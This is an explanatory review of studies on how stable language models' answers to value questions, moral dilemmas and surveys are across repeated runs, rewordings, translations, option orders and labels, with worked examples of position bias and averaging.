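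Developers who want the same answer every time often set the temperature to zero, which in most software means greedy decoding. This removes random sampling but does not guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues ran twenty models at T = 0 and found that each model's agreement with itself across runs ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median of about 99.5%. Six models never varied. Even 99.5% agreement, if it applied equally to every question, would give a flip rate of about 5% over ten runs.

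Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of their responses to harmful requests changed category over five runs at temperature 0. Some of these changes came from the judge, another language model that sorted the responses into categories. Larsen attributes at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 changes to the judge alone.

The remaining variation comes from the arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations, with much smaller rounding errors. If the top two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can reverse their order. Later tokens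 depend on the one chosen, so the rest of the response may also change.

The output varies because the order of operations, and therefore the errors, can change from run to run. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it carries out the calculation. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the service. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a large open model produced 80 different responses in 1,000 runs at T = 0. With software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical. Didenko and colleagues say that such software reduces processing speed by roughly a third, and that online services currently do not guarantee identical output.

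A small model on one person's laptop or phone usually handles one request at a time, so this source of variation should be much weaker there. Moving to another device or updating the software could still change some answers, because the additions may then happen in a different order.

Repeatable output can hide how close a model is to being undecided. Under greedy decoding, a model that favours one action by 51% to 49% has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that favours it by 99% to 1%. A slight rewording might reverse the first model's answer every time but would probably not affect the second's.

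Greedy decoding can also misrepresent a model on a scale with several options. Suppose a model's probabilities for a PVQ40 item are 30% for 2, 25% for 4, 25% for 5 and 20% for 6. At T = 0 the model always answers 2 ("not like me") because that is the most likely single option, although 70% of its sampled answers would be in the upper half of the scale.

Didenko and colleagues cite a related warning from Miller that setting T = 0 may merely turn variation between runs into variation between questions. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The same figures result if the probability of "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions and greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1. Estimating the average to the same precision would then take three times as many questions with the rounded answers as with the probabilities themselves.

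Setting T = 0 is still useful because two people who send an assistant the same words will nearly always get the same answer. This may matter a lot if the task is to treat people equally. But someone who wants to know how firmly a model favours an answer has to sample it repeatedly at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly.

### How many runs are worth making

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a model gives its usual answer 73% of the time, the share observed in ten runs will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and the share in 100 runs by about 4. Libovický found that mean squared differences took about 100 samples to stabilize. Among the earlier studies he lists that report a number of samples, most used between 1 and 10. This is a bigger problem for claims about a particular scenario or PVQ40 item than for averages over all of INVP, where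 errors on 1,613 scenarios largely cancel out.

Repeating the same prompt soon stops adding much information about which answer a model favours in general. Averaging over twelve wordings of a question, with ten runs of each, divides the variance due to random sampling by 120 but the variance due to wording by only 12. Didenko and colleagues report an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient (where 1 is perfect) only from 0.347 to 0.365. Most of the unreliability in that case came from sources other than random sampling.

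## Wording, spelling, framing and language

Mistral-7B never changed a PVQ40 rating in ten identical runs, but it kept only 20.51% of its answers after one kind of small change to the prompt, which Du and colleagues do not name. It was most likely a change to the answer options rather than a paraphrase or misspelling. Du and colleagues list, for each value, how often the majority answer survived each type of change. Weighting these figures by the number of items per value gives Mistral-7B an average of 34% for changes to the answer options, 58.5% for paraphrases and 76% for misspellings.

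Even 58.5% is poor for a model with a flip rate of 0%. A user who rewords a question has about a 40% chance of getting a different rating, although the model looks perfectly consistent when the question is repeated word for word.

### Paraphrases and misspellings in four small models

The first two columns of figures below show the results of the same calculation for all four models. The last column compares each model's ranking of the ten values on the original questionnaire with its ranking on the paraphrased versions.

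| Model | PVQ40 answers kept after a paraphrase | PVQ40 answers kept after misspellings | Rank correlation after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 38.5% | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.5% | 66% | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.5% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5% | 65% | 0.87 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than misspellings did for every model except GLM4-9B. Llama-3-8B kept about two thirds of its answers when one to four words contained a typing error, but only a quarter after a paraphrase, not far above the 17% expected from random answers. The students who checked the paraphrases kept 95% of their answers.

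Mistral-7B's figures are the easiest to interpret. It gave the same answer all ten times to each item in every version of the questionnaire, so random sampling can hardly explain why its answers differ between versions. GLM4-9B's figures are much harder to interpret because its majority answer over ten runs depends partly on chance. If a model picks one rating 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of ten runs of the same prompt will have the same majority answer only about 61% of the time. GLM4-9B kept almost the same share of its answers after paraphrases as after misspellings, which suggests that much of the change in its answers is due to chance.

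The models' rankings of values were more stable than their individual ratings. Mistral-7B changed more than two in five ratings after a paraphrase, but its ranking of the ten values hardly changed. Benevolence and hedonism swapped the top two places, power and tradition swapped the bottom two, and the other six values kept their places. The ranking for the paraphrased questionnaires averages over five wordings, so a single paraphrase would probably have changed it more.

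The small models were far more stable on INVP's scenarios than on PVQ40. For the median pair of values, the majority choice stayed the same after 90% to 94% of paraphrases, depending on the model, and 95% to 99% of misspellings. The students' choices were about as stable, with 91% unchanged when the scenarios were reworded. Choices between some pairs were less stable. Mistral-7B kept only 60% of its choices between power and tradition after a paraphrase, although figures for single pairs can rest on very few scenarios. The comparison with PVQ40 is also uneven, because INVP has fewer options.

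Wording can also affect how random a model's answers are. Qwen2.5-7B had a flip rate of 52.5% on the original PVQ40, but the rate ranged from 25% to 62.5% across the five paraphrases. A flip rate measured with one wording therefore depends on that wording as well as the model. The number of misspelled words mattered less. Du and colleagues report a mild decline in consistency as errors accumulate, and GLM4-9B's flip rate for choices of value on INVP rose from 0% with one misspelled word to 4.5% with four. On PVQ40, however, Llama-3-8B's flip rate fell from 85% to 75%.

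Stated confidence predicts robustness to wording no better than it predicts consistency across runs. For Mistral-7B on the paraphrased PVQ40, the correlation between confidence and retention was −0.79, so higher confidence went with less robust answers. Across models and tasks, the correlations for paraphrases and misspellings ranged from −0.97 to 0.54. Each correlation may rest on only four or five altered versions, which would explain the wide range.

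### Why a repeatable answer can be fragile

Repeating a prompt tests only the random draw, while rewording it changes the scores.

Suppose a model's favoured option leads the other by 1.0, and a paraphrase lowers that lead by 1.5, putting the other option ahead by 0.5. The probability of the originally favoured option changes as follows.

| Temperature | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
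| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 8% |

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's answers vary under both wordings, and the paraphrase only changes how often each one appears. At T = 0.2, the model almost always gives one answer under the original wording and the opposite answer under the paraphrase. The paraphrase shifts the scores by the same amount at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answers more repeatable but no less sensitive to wording, and it turns moderate shifts in the scores into almost complete reversals. Mistral-7B's results fit this pattern.

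A developer who can run each question ten times should therefore use ten different wordings, and repeat only a few prompts to see how much of the variation is random.

### Large models that kept their answers

Moore and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for stability. They used GPT-4 to write questions about controversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, such as euthanasia and nuclear power, and about uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and national parks. Their dataset contains 8,005 questions on 335 topics, or 3,793 on 180 topics without translations. The 3,793 include five wordings of each question, so only about 760 are distinct, which is still far more than PVQ40 has.

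Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and found that only three of the 657 on controversial topics changed the meaning. By contrast, annotators who spoke Chinese, German or Japanese thought that all the paraphrases of a question asked the same thing in just 69% of cases. Moore and colleagues point out that this is significantly better than guessing, but some of the inconsistency they measured in those languages could come from faulty paraphrases.

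The main results cover Llama 2, Llama 3 and a Japanese model from Stability AI, each with 70 billion parameters; Command R, with 35 billion; Yi, with 34 billion; and GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The models answered each prompt once at temperature 0. For comparison, 81 people in the United States answered several paraphrases of the same questions, and another 84 answered several related questions about one topic.

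The large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, both across paraphrases and across related questions. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the tuned Llama 3 70B, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.46. This comparison favours the models because people gave no probabilities. The gap narrowed when Moore and colleagues used entropy instead.

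None of this shows that small models are stable. Moore and colleagues also queried Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they give no consistency scores for either and say that small models' formatting failures kept them from investigating whether the findings hold at other sizes. Llama 2 7B tended to choose options by their position. They also cite Shu and colleagues, who found that models of up to 13 billion parameters changed their answers to personality tests considerably after edits as trivial as adding a double space at the end of a question.

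These results look much better than those of Du and colleagues, but the number of answer options, and not only model size, could account for much of the difference. Moore and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions, and the small models did well on INVP, which also has two options. A fair test would give small and large models the same questions with the same options and score them with the same measure.

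### Contested topics and related questions

The large models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent across related questions, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Consistency also varied among controversial topics. Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The human participants varied by topic in a similar way, while base models were more uniform.

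GPT-4 labeled the topics as controversial or uncontroversial, and human annotators only partly agreed with the labels. They considered 77% of the topics labeled controversial to be controversial, but also 46% of those labeled uncontroversial.

Some answers to related questions are scored as inconsistent even though they are compatible. The questions on euthanasia, for example, include whether it should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can coherently answer "yes" to both, but the scoring counts the first answer as support for euthanasia and the second as opposition. Moore and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, where someone opposes euthanasia morally but not legally. They therefore expect less consistency across related questions than across paraphrases. Only the paraphrases test whether a model gives the same answer to the same question.

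The low score on women's rights may also make the models look more consistent than they are. "Yes" counts as support in all four questions on that topic, so a model that always said "yes" would be perfectly consistent there, though it would contradict itself on euthanasia. Because the models leaned towards "yes", Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions on which "yes" means support, and overall consistency hardly changed. The lean is therefore unlikely to explain their general result, but it could still affect comparisons between individual topics.

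### Changing how a story is told

Everyday users usually tell a story from their own side, and rarely ask for an opinion on a topic like euthanasia in one neutral sentence. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much the way a story is told affects a model's verdict. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

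All four models were large. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, while the developers of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have not published their sizes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

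Surface edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts. These edits removed a sentence, altered an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Most of these changes were probably random, because repeated runs on the original posts gave different verdicts for 4% to 13% of them. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts, well above that baseline. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed with the point of view.

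One of the two changes in point of view kept the first person but removed the forum's own vocabulary and ended with the question "Am I at fault?" The other told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". Both changed more than the perspective, since a post without the forum's vocabulary may no longer lead a model to assign blame the way the forum's users do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say they also adapted the instructions to each version's format, so differences in the instructions could explain some of the 24.3%.

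Instructions can strongly affect verdicts. In a separate test on 1,200 original and rewritten posts, set-ups that differed only in where the instructions appeared, or in whether the model explained itself before giving its verdict, agreed on 67.6% of verdicts. This suggests that instructions matter more than point of view, but the sample exaggerates the difference because it had equal numbers of cases from four categories of blame. These included cases where no one was at fault, in which verdicts were the easiest to change.

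Verdicts were generally less stable in unclear cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and measured the spread of the verdicts. The wider the spread, the more often rewriting the post changed the verdict, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. This fits Moore and colleagues' findings on controversial topics, where models' answers may also be almost evenly split.

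Repeated runs can therefore help identify the questions on which a model is sensitive to wording, but only if its answers vary between runs. Mistral-7B's answers did not vary on any PVQ40 item, so repeated runs could not have helped there.

### Which changes ought to matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short cues that favoured or harmed the narrator. When narrators reported that other people blamed them, or admitted to reacting the same way before, the models blamed them more. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the models often blamed them more instead of less.

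Some of these responses are reasonable. A person who admits to a pattern of overreacting has supplied a new fact, which a judge should consider. Insisting that one did nothing wrong adds no information about what happened, although it might also put off a human judge. The table sorts the changes by whether they should alter an answer, and several of these classifications are open to dispute.

| Change | Should the answer stay the same? |
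|---|---|
| A misspelled but recognisable word | Yes |
| A faithful paraphrase | Yes |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the weather | Yes |
| A removed sentence | Yes, if the sentence had no bearing on the conflict |
| The same facts in the third person | Usually, though people's accounts of their own conduct may deserve more doubt |
| The narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong | Yes |
| A report that everyone sides with the narrator | Usually, since the narrator chose whom to ask |
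| An admission that the narrator has acted this way before | Not necessarily, because it is evidence |
| A related question on the same topic | Not necessarily, because it is a different question |
| A translation | Usually, unless the language suggests different local customs |

The evidence on point of view and one-sided cues comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who tested only large models. Small models may well be at least as sensitive, given how many PVQ40 ratings they change after a plain paraphrase.

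Two people in the same dispute may also each ask a model for advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models endorsed both conflicting perspectives in nearly half of the cases from the same forum. If two spouses' calendar assistants behaved like this, each spouse would hear that the other should give way.

### The same question in another language

Moore and colleagues translated questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese and found that the large models gave fairly similar answers in all four languages. They had no human comparison for this result, because participants who speak several of these languages are hard to find.

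All the models were most consistent when answering questions about American topics in English, even Yi 34B, which a Chinese company developed. When Moore and colleagues kept the American topics and changed only the language, the models were still slightly more consistent in English. The change affected GPT-4o less than the others. Llama 2 70B had the most trouble outside English, but Meta did not intend it for other languages.

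A model can be consistent within each language but not between languages. For example, it could support nuclear power in all five German wordings of a question and oppose it in all five Japanese wordings. A developer who tested only one of these languages would miss the contradiction. Du and colleagues tested their small models only in English, so their results don't show whether Qwen2.5-7B, for example, would give the same ratings in Chinese.

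A model's answer may change after translation because the translation is inaccurate, because the model knows the language less well, or because it infers where the user lives. That inference is sometimes legitimate, since someone who asks in Japanese whether it is rude to leave a tip probably wants to know about Japanese customs. But if the question names a country, as a question about American gun laws does, the model has much less reason to change its answer with the language. Moore and colleagues kept the country the same when they compared languages, which removes some of this ambiguity.

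The language a model reasons in is a separate factor from the language of the prompt. Moore and colleagues read the answer from the first token, before the model could reason, so their multiple-choice results reflect only the language of the prompt. A model that reasons first may receive a question in Japanese, reason in English and answer in Japanese. If its answer differs from the one it gives to the same question in English, the language of the question must be the cause, because it reasoned in English both times. If it reasons in Japanese about the Japanese question, the difference could come from the language of the question or the language of the reasoning.

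Researchers can separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning's language by asking the same question in both languages and requiring reasoning in each, which gives four combinations. If the answers follow the language of the reasoning, a developer could treat users more equally by making the model always reason in one language. But small models may not follow such an instruction reliably. Du and colleagues told their models to answer in English, but one of Qwen2.5-7B's faulty replies was in German.

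## Order, labels and number of answer options

For three of the four small models that Du and colleagues tested, changing how the answer options were listed altered more of the majority ratings on PVQ40 than rewording the question did. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which kept 51% of its majority ratings after the listing changed. Qwen2.5-7B kept 37%, Mistral-7B 34% and GLM4-9B 27%. These figures again weight each value by its number of items.

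On the altered questionnaires, Mistral-7B kept two thirds of its original ratings for benevolence but only 8% for each of tradition and conformity. Even so, its ranking of the ten values correlated 0.88 with its original ranking.

### Position bias and label bias

A model answers a multiple-choice question by writing a label, such as "A" or "2", which gets a score like any other token. That score can depend on the option's content, its position in the list and its label. Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position, such as the last, while label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as "A", wherever it appears. The two can't be told apart in an ordinary list, because "A" always comes first.

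To separate the two, researchers change one thing at a time. For example, the scenario about Tom's homework originally lists "A. talk" first and "B. ban" second. The table shows how often three simple models would keep their original action after each change.

| Change | New list | Follows the content | Always picks second place | Always picks label B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the contents | A. ban, B. talk | 100% | 0% | 0% |
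| Change the order, with each label moving along | B. ban, A. talk | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Swap the labels only | B. talk, A. ban | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Use new labels | 1. talk, 2. ban | 100% | 100% | Depends on the new labels |

Random answers would match the original about half the time, so a retention rate well below 50% is a sign of bias.

### Llama-3-8B and the second option

Du and colleagues made three of these changes to INVP: they swapped the contents, changed the order, and replaced letters with numbers or numbers with letters. Llama-3-8B kept only 33% of its value choices and 36% of its action choices after the contents were swapped, 52% and 44.6% after the order changed, and about 87% after the labels changed. Its answers already vary between identical runs, so 87% may be close to what it would score with no change.

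Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second, so swapping the options often reversed its choice. In an agent, this bias could lead to systematic favouritism. For example, if a calendar assistant's software always lists work appointments before family ones, a bias towards the second option would favour family in every close conflict, without anyone intending it.

Du and colleagues conclude that labels do not seem to drive this bias, because new labels changed the answers so little. But replacing A and B with 1 and 2 leaves the later label on the second option, so a model that prefers the later label would also keep its answers. Changing the order, which moves each option together with its label, is a better test. If only position mattered, this would lower the retention rate as much as swapping the contents, but it lowered it less. Labels may therefore play some part, although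 near-random answers would also pull the retention rate towards 50%.

The flip rates for value choices suggest that many answers did come close to a coin toss when the order changed.

| Model | Original | Contents swapped | Order changed | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 30.8% | 79.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.6% |

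One possible explanation is that two biases normally reinforce each other, and a new order makes them conflict. Suppose a model has no preference between two actions, but second place adds 2 to an option's score and the label B adds 1.5. In a normal list, B is second and leads by 3.5. At a temperature of 1, the model picks B 97% of the time, and the chance that its answer changes within ten runs is 26%. If B moves to first place, the option in second place leads by only 0.5, and the chance that the answer changes rises to 99%.

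This may fit Llama-3-8B, but it fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, since that model chose the two positions about equally often on the original questions. Listing B before A is also unusual, which alone may make answers less certain.

### Errors in the reported results

Du and colleagues write that Mistral-7B and GLM4-9B became notably less consistent when the order of the options changed, but in their own figures those two models had flip rates of 0.8% and 0%. The large increases were in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they probably named the wrong models.

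They also report a combined flip rate of 54.7% for Llama-3-8B's value choices across the three changes, but the mean of the three separate rates is 45.3%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the combined figure may be the share of questions where the choice did not flip. For Qwen2.5-7B on PVQ40, they report a combined rate of 62.5%, but the mean is 50%, and there is no equally obvious explanation. The other ten combined rates match the means of their separate rates. The separate rates are therefore safer to use, though an error in one of them could also explain a mismatch.

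When the order changed, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's actions that served the value it had just chosen fell from 89.4% to 77.5%. Du and colleagues single out this drop and write that the other models' rates stayed high, but Llama-3-8B's rate fell further, from 98.3% to 80.5%.

Even a match of 98% is weak evidence that the chosen value guided the action. In the Tom scenario, the value listed second belongs to the action listed second. A model that always picked the second option in both lists would match perfectly without considering either value.

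### Moral dilemmas with new labels

The position and label of an option also affect models' answers to life-and-death dilemmas. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study in which Takemoto asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dilemma presents two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto had concluded that most models shared some human preferences, such as saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

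Oh and Demberg found that the scenarios did not divide groups evenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In the scenarios about group size, the larger group was "Case 1" 6,256 times and "Case 2" 2,086 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour larger groups 75% of the time. In the scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always had the same label, so always answering "Case 1" would look like an absolute preference for one group.

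They generated new scenarios in which each group was equally likely to be on either side. The next table shows the share of answers that changed when they altered the format of these scenarios, so here a lower figure means more stability.

| Change | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped, texts in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Texts swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
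| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Double bars between sections of the prompt | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Mistral-7B shows a nearly pure position bias. Swapping only the labels left its choice unchanged in 90% of cases, while swapping the texts reversed it in 78%. The same family of models seemed stable on INVP, which suggests that a model that seems stable on one kind of question may still have a strong position bias on another.

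Llama-3-8B's results are harder to interpret because the models answered with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with identical prompts. The double bars changed 28% of Llama-3-8B's answers, which is a rough upper limit on the changes due to randomness alone. Swapping the texts added at least 15 points to that, compared with at least 8 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model was more robust to this change, but 37% of its answers still changed when "Case 2" came before "Case 1".

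With balanced scenarios, many apparent preferences disappeared. One version of OLMo, an open model, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time and showed almost no preference on most dimensions. The larger models still had some clear preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg's results support the claim that the format often decides a model's answer when two serious considerations conflict. They go further and infer that models cannot reason morally about these dilemmas, but someone who finds two deaths equally bad might also name whichever came first. On scenarios without a real dilemma, the models answered accurately across different prompts, so the format probably has the most influence when the options are close.

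### Averaging over both orders

A researcher can correct for position bias by asking a question in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model recommends the ban for Tom 80% of the time when the ban is second, but only 30% of the time when it is first. With the first order alone, the model appears to have a strong preference for conformity over benevolence. The average over both orders is

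(80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%

so most of the apparent preference is gone. The model picks second place 80% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, an average of 75%. Its choices depend much more on position than on the actions.

Scores give a more exact picture. Let c be the ban's lead because of its content, and s the advantage of being second, including the advantage of the second label. At a temperature of 1, the lead equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the ban. This gives two equations:

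c + s = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

c − s = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

Adding them gives c = 0.27, and subtracting gives s = 1.12. Position therefore counts about four times as much as content in this example. Without position bias, a lead of 0.27 would make the model recommend the ban 57% of the time, close to the average of 55%.

The average is less accurate when the bias is very strong. If c = 1 and s = 5, the model recommends the ban 99.8% of the time when it is listed second and 1.8% when it is listed first. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, but without the order bias the model would recommend the ban 73% of the time. A strong bias can therefore hide a real preference as well as create a false one, so researchers should report the results for each order along with the average.

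Rotating the list of answer options puts every option in every place once and takes only as many versions as there are options. Reversing the list does this only when there are two options, since with three, for example, the middle one stays in the middle. Rotation would make a rating scale confusing, though, because "very much like me" could end up directly before "not like me at all".

Averaging helps a researcher but not a user, who sees an answer from only one order. A developer could run the question in both orders and let the agent act only if the answers agree. In the first example, both answers would choose the ban 24% of the time and the talk 14% of the time, and the agent would refer the other 62% of cases to the user. This doubles the computation, but that is often acceptable with a small model. Asking for free text removes the list of options, though written answers have other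 problems.

### How much is left in surveys

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this kind of averaging to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The researchers read the probability of each label and, for questions with up to six options, used every possible order. They used up to 5,000 orders for questions with more options, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models.

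A-bias, a measure of label bias, is the average probability of "A" over all orders of the k options, minus 1/k. With two options, an unbiased model scores 0 and a model that always answers "A" scores 0.5. All the models tested had a substantial A-bias. It was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

In this test, "A" always came first, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled labels and positions independently in an experiment on GPT-2, Pythia and several other older base models. Label bias and position bias both appeared on most questions, but label bias was more common, and position bias declined more as models got larger. When the label "I" replaced "B", small models tended to choose "I", which supports the explanation that models tend to choose letters that often begin English sentences as words.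 With labels such as R, S and N, label bias declined somewhat, but position bias grew.

Averaging over the orders left the base models with nearly equal probabilities for all options, whatever their size and whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

Here p_i is the averaged probability of option i. H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. The base models had an H of about 1 on every question. The tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census data. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census data than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

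The models could produce this result without answering erratically. A model that always picks "A" is completely predictable in every order, but its answers average to an even split over all orders. Entropy also stays high when a model has a modest preference. A split of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.97, and one of 70% to 30% has an entropy of 0.88.

### From census questions to values

Census questions are a poor test of values because they ask about things like sex, health insurance and income, which a model doesn't have. Since the model has no reason to favour one answer over another, its answers should ideally be split nearly evenly. A scenario such as Tom's describes a problem and two responses, so its content gives a model a basis for choosing between them.

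Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their tests on about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys and about 2,300 from international surveys, including the World Values Survey. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. The results were very similar to those for census questions, and all the models' answers were closer to an even split across the options than to the answers of any group of people. These results do not show that models lack preferences, because a model that mildly favoured one answer to every question could also be closer to an even split than to people with strong views.

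These results undermine many claims about which groups a model represents. When a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, the model seems most similar to whichever group's answers are also the most evenly spread. Earlier researchers had found that base models matched the opinions of people with low incomes and moderate politics especially well. In those surveys, these were the income group and the political group with the most evenly spread answers.

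The small tuned models in Du and colleagues' study seem to respond to more than the format. When the answer options on INVP changed, the models' rankings of the ten values still correlated with the originals. For value choices, the correlations were 0.89 for GLM4-9B, 0.87 for Mistral-7B, 0.82 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, whereas random choices would have produced no correlation. These figures somewhat overstate the models' stability, because a third of the altered prompts changed only the labels and left any position bias in place. Still, the drift towards an even split seems to carry over only partly to detailed scenarios. It probably applies more to short survey questions, and more to Llama-3-8B than to GLM4-9B.

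### The last option and longer scales

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine tuned models on 62 value questions from the World Values Survey. Seven of the models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model answered the original and eleven altered versions of every question, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

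All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 21 times as often (an increase of over 2,000%), so it must rarely have chosen the option when it came first. This agrees with Llama-3-8B's preference for the second of two options, since the second is also the last.

It is unclear whether this is purely a position bias, because Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal in two different ways. In one place, they reverse the answers but keep the numbers in order, so "very important" changes from 1 to 5. In their printed example, each answer keeps its number. Only the method in the example separates position from label. The example also puts "Don't know" at the end of the original list, so a preference for the last option could explain some of the refusals by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which often gave no usable answer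 in more than 30% of interviews.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the preference for the last option to a bias in people, who tend to favour later options when an interviewer reads the list aloud. However, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that none of its nine models matched human patterns on all five biases it examined, and that all of them reacted to changes that do not affect people. It also found no steady trend with model size, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues found larger models generally more robust. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for "A" instead. Because the direction of the bias varies, a developer has to test the model with the list format it will use.

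Longer scales made answers less robust for nearly all the models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change. The two largest models often did so on over half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B averaged under 5%.

This is a very strict measure, because random variation alone can make two distributions differ. If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time and a change has no effect, two sets of 25 answers will split between the options in exactly the same way only about 19% of the time. With ten options in use, an exact match is usually even less likely. Some of the apparent instability on longer scales is therefore random variation.

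### Adding options to the same scenarios

Du and colleagues' test with extra options is more informative because the scenarios stayed the same. They added four answers to the two values in each INVP scenario: the first value is more likely, the second is more likely, neutral, and no wish to take a stance. They expanded the action choices in the same way. The flip rates over ten runs changed as follows.

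| Model | Value, 2 options | Value, 6 options | Action, 2 options | Action, 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0% | 56.7% | 0% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 43.3% | 29.3% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 30.5% | 27% | 18.7% |

With more answer options, GLM4-9B went from the most stable model to the least stable, even though the scenarios were the same. Qwen2.5-7B instead became slightly more stable on values and clearly more stable on actions, which Du and colleagues tentatively attribute to recent improvements in the model.

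A simpler explanation is that some of the new options gave undecided models an answer they could repeat. A model that is evenly split between two values and has to choose one will almost certainly change its answer within ten runs. If it can answer "neutral" and does so 95% of the time, the chance of a change falls to about 40%. The model is still undecided, but its answers now show this consistently. In a calendar assistant, a consistent "neutral" would be useful because the software could then ask the user.

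Some of GLM4-9B's changed answers may differ only in how strongly they favour a value. Sorting the six answer options into four groups (first value, second value, neutral and no stance) before counting would separate these changes from reversals.

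## Free text and actions compared with fixed options

Even six answer options leave out most of what a model could say about Tom's homework. People who ask a model for advice usually want a few sentences, not a letter from a list. A stable choice from a list is useful to them only if it matches the advice the model would write.

### The objection to forced choice

The objection to multiple-choice tests of values comes mainly from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They examined the Political Compass Test, which presents 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

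Röttger and colleagues listed the options without that instruction, and their ten models often failed to choose. Two versions of Mistral-7B gave a valid answer to 76% and 71% of the propositions, Llama 2 7B to 6.5%, and three of the four GPT models to none. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95, argued for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6. If a model takes a side only when a prompt forces it to, that choice is weak evidence of how it normally answers. The Llama 2 models obeyed a plain instruction to choose, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

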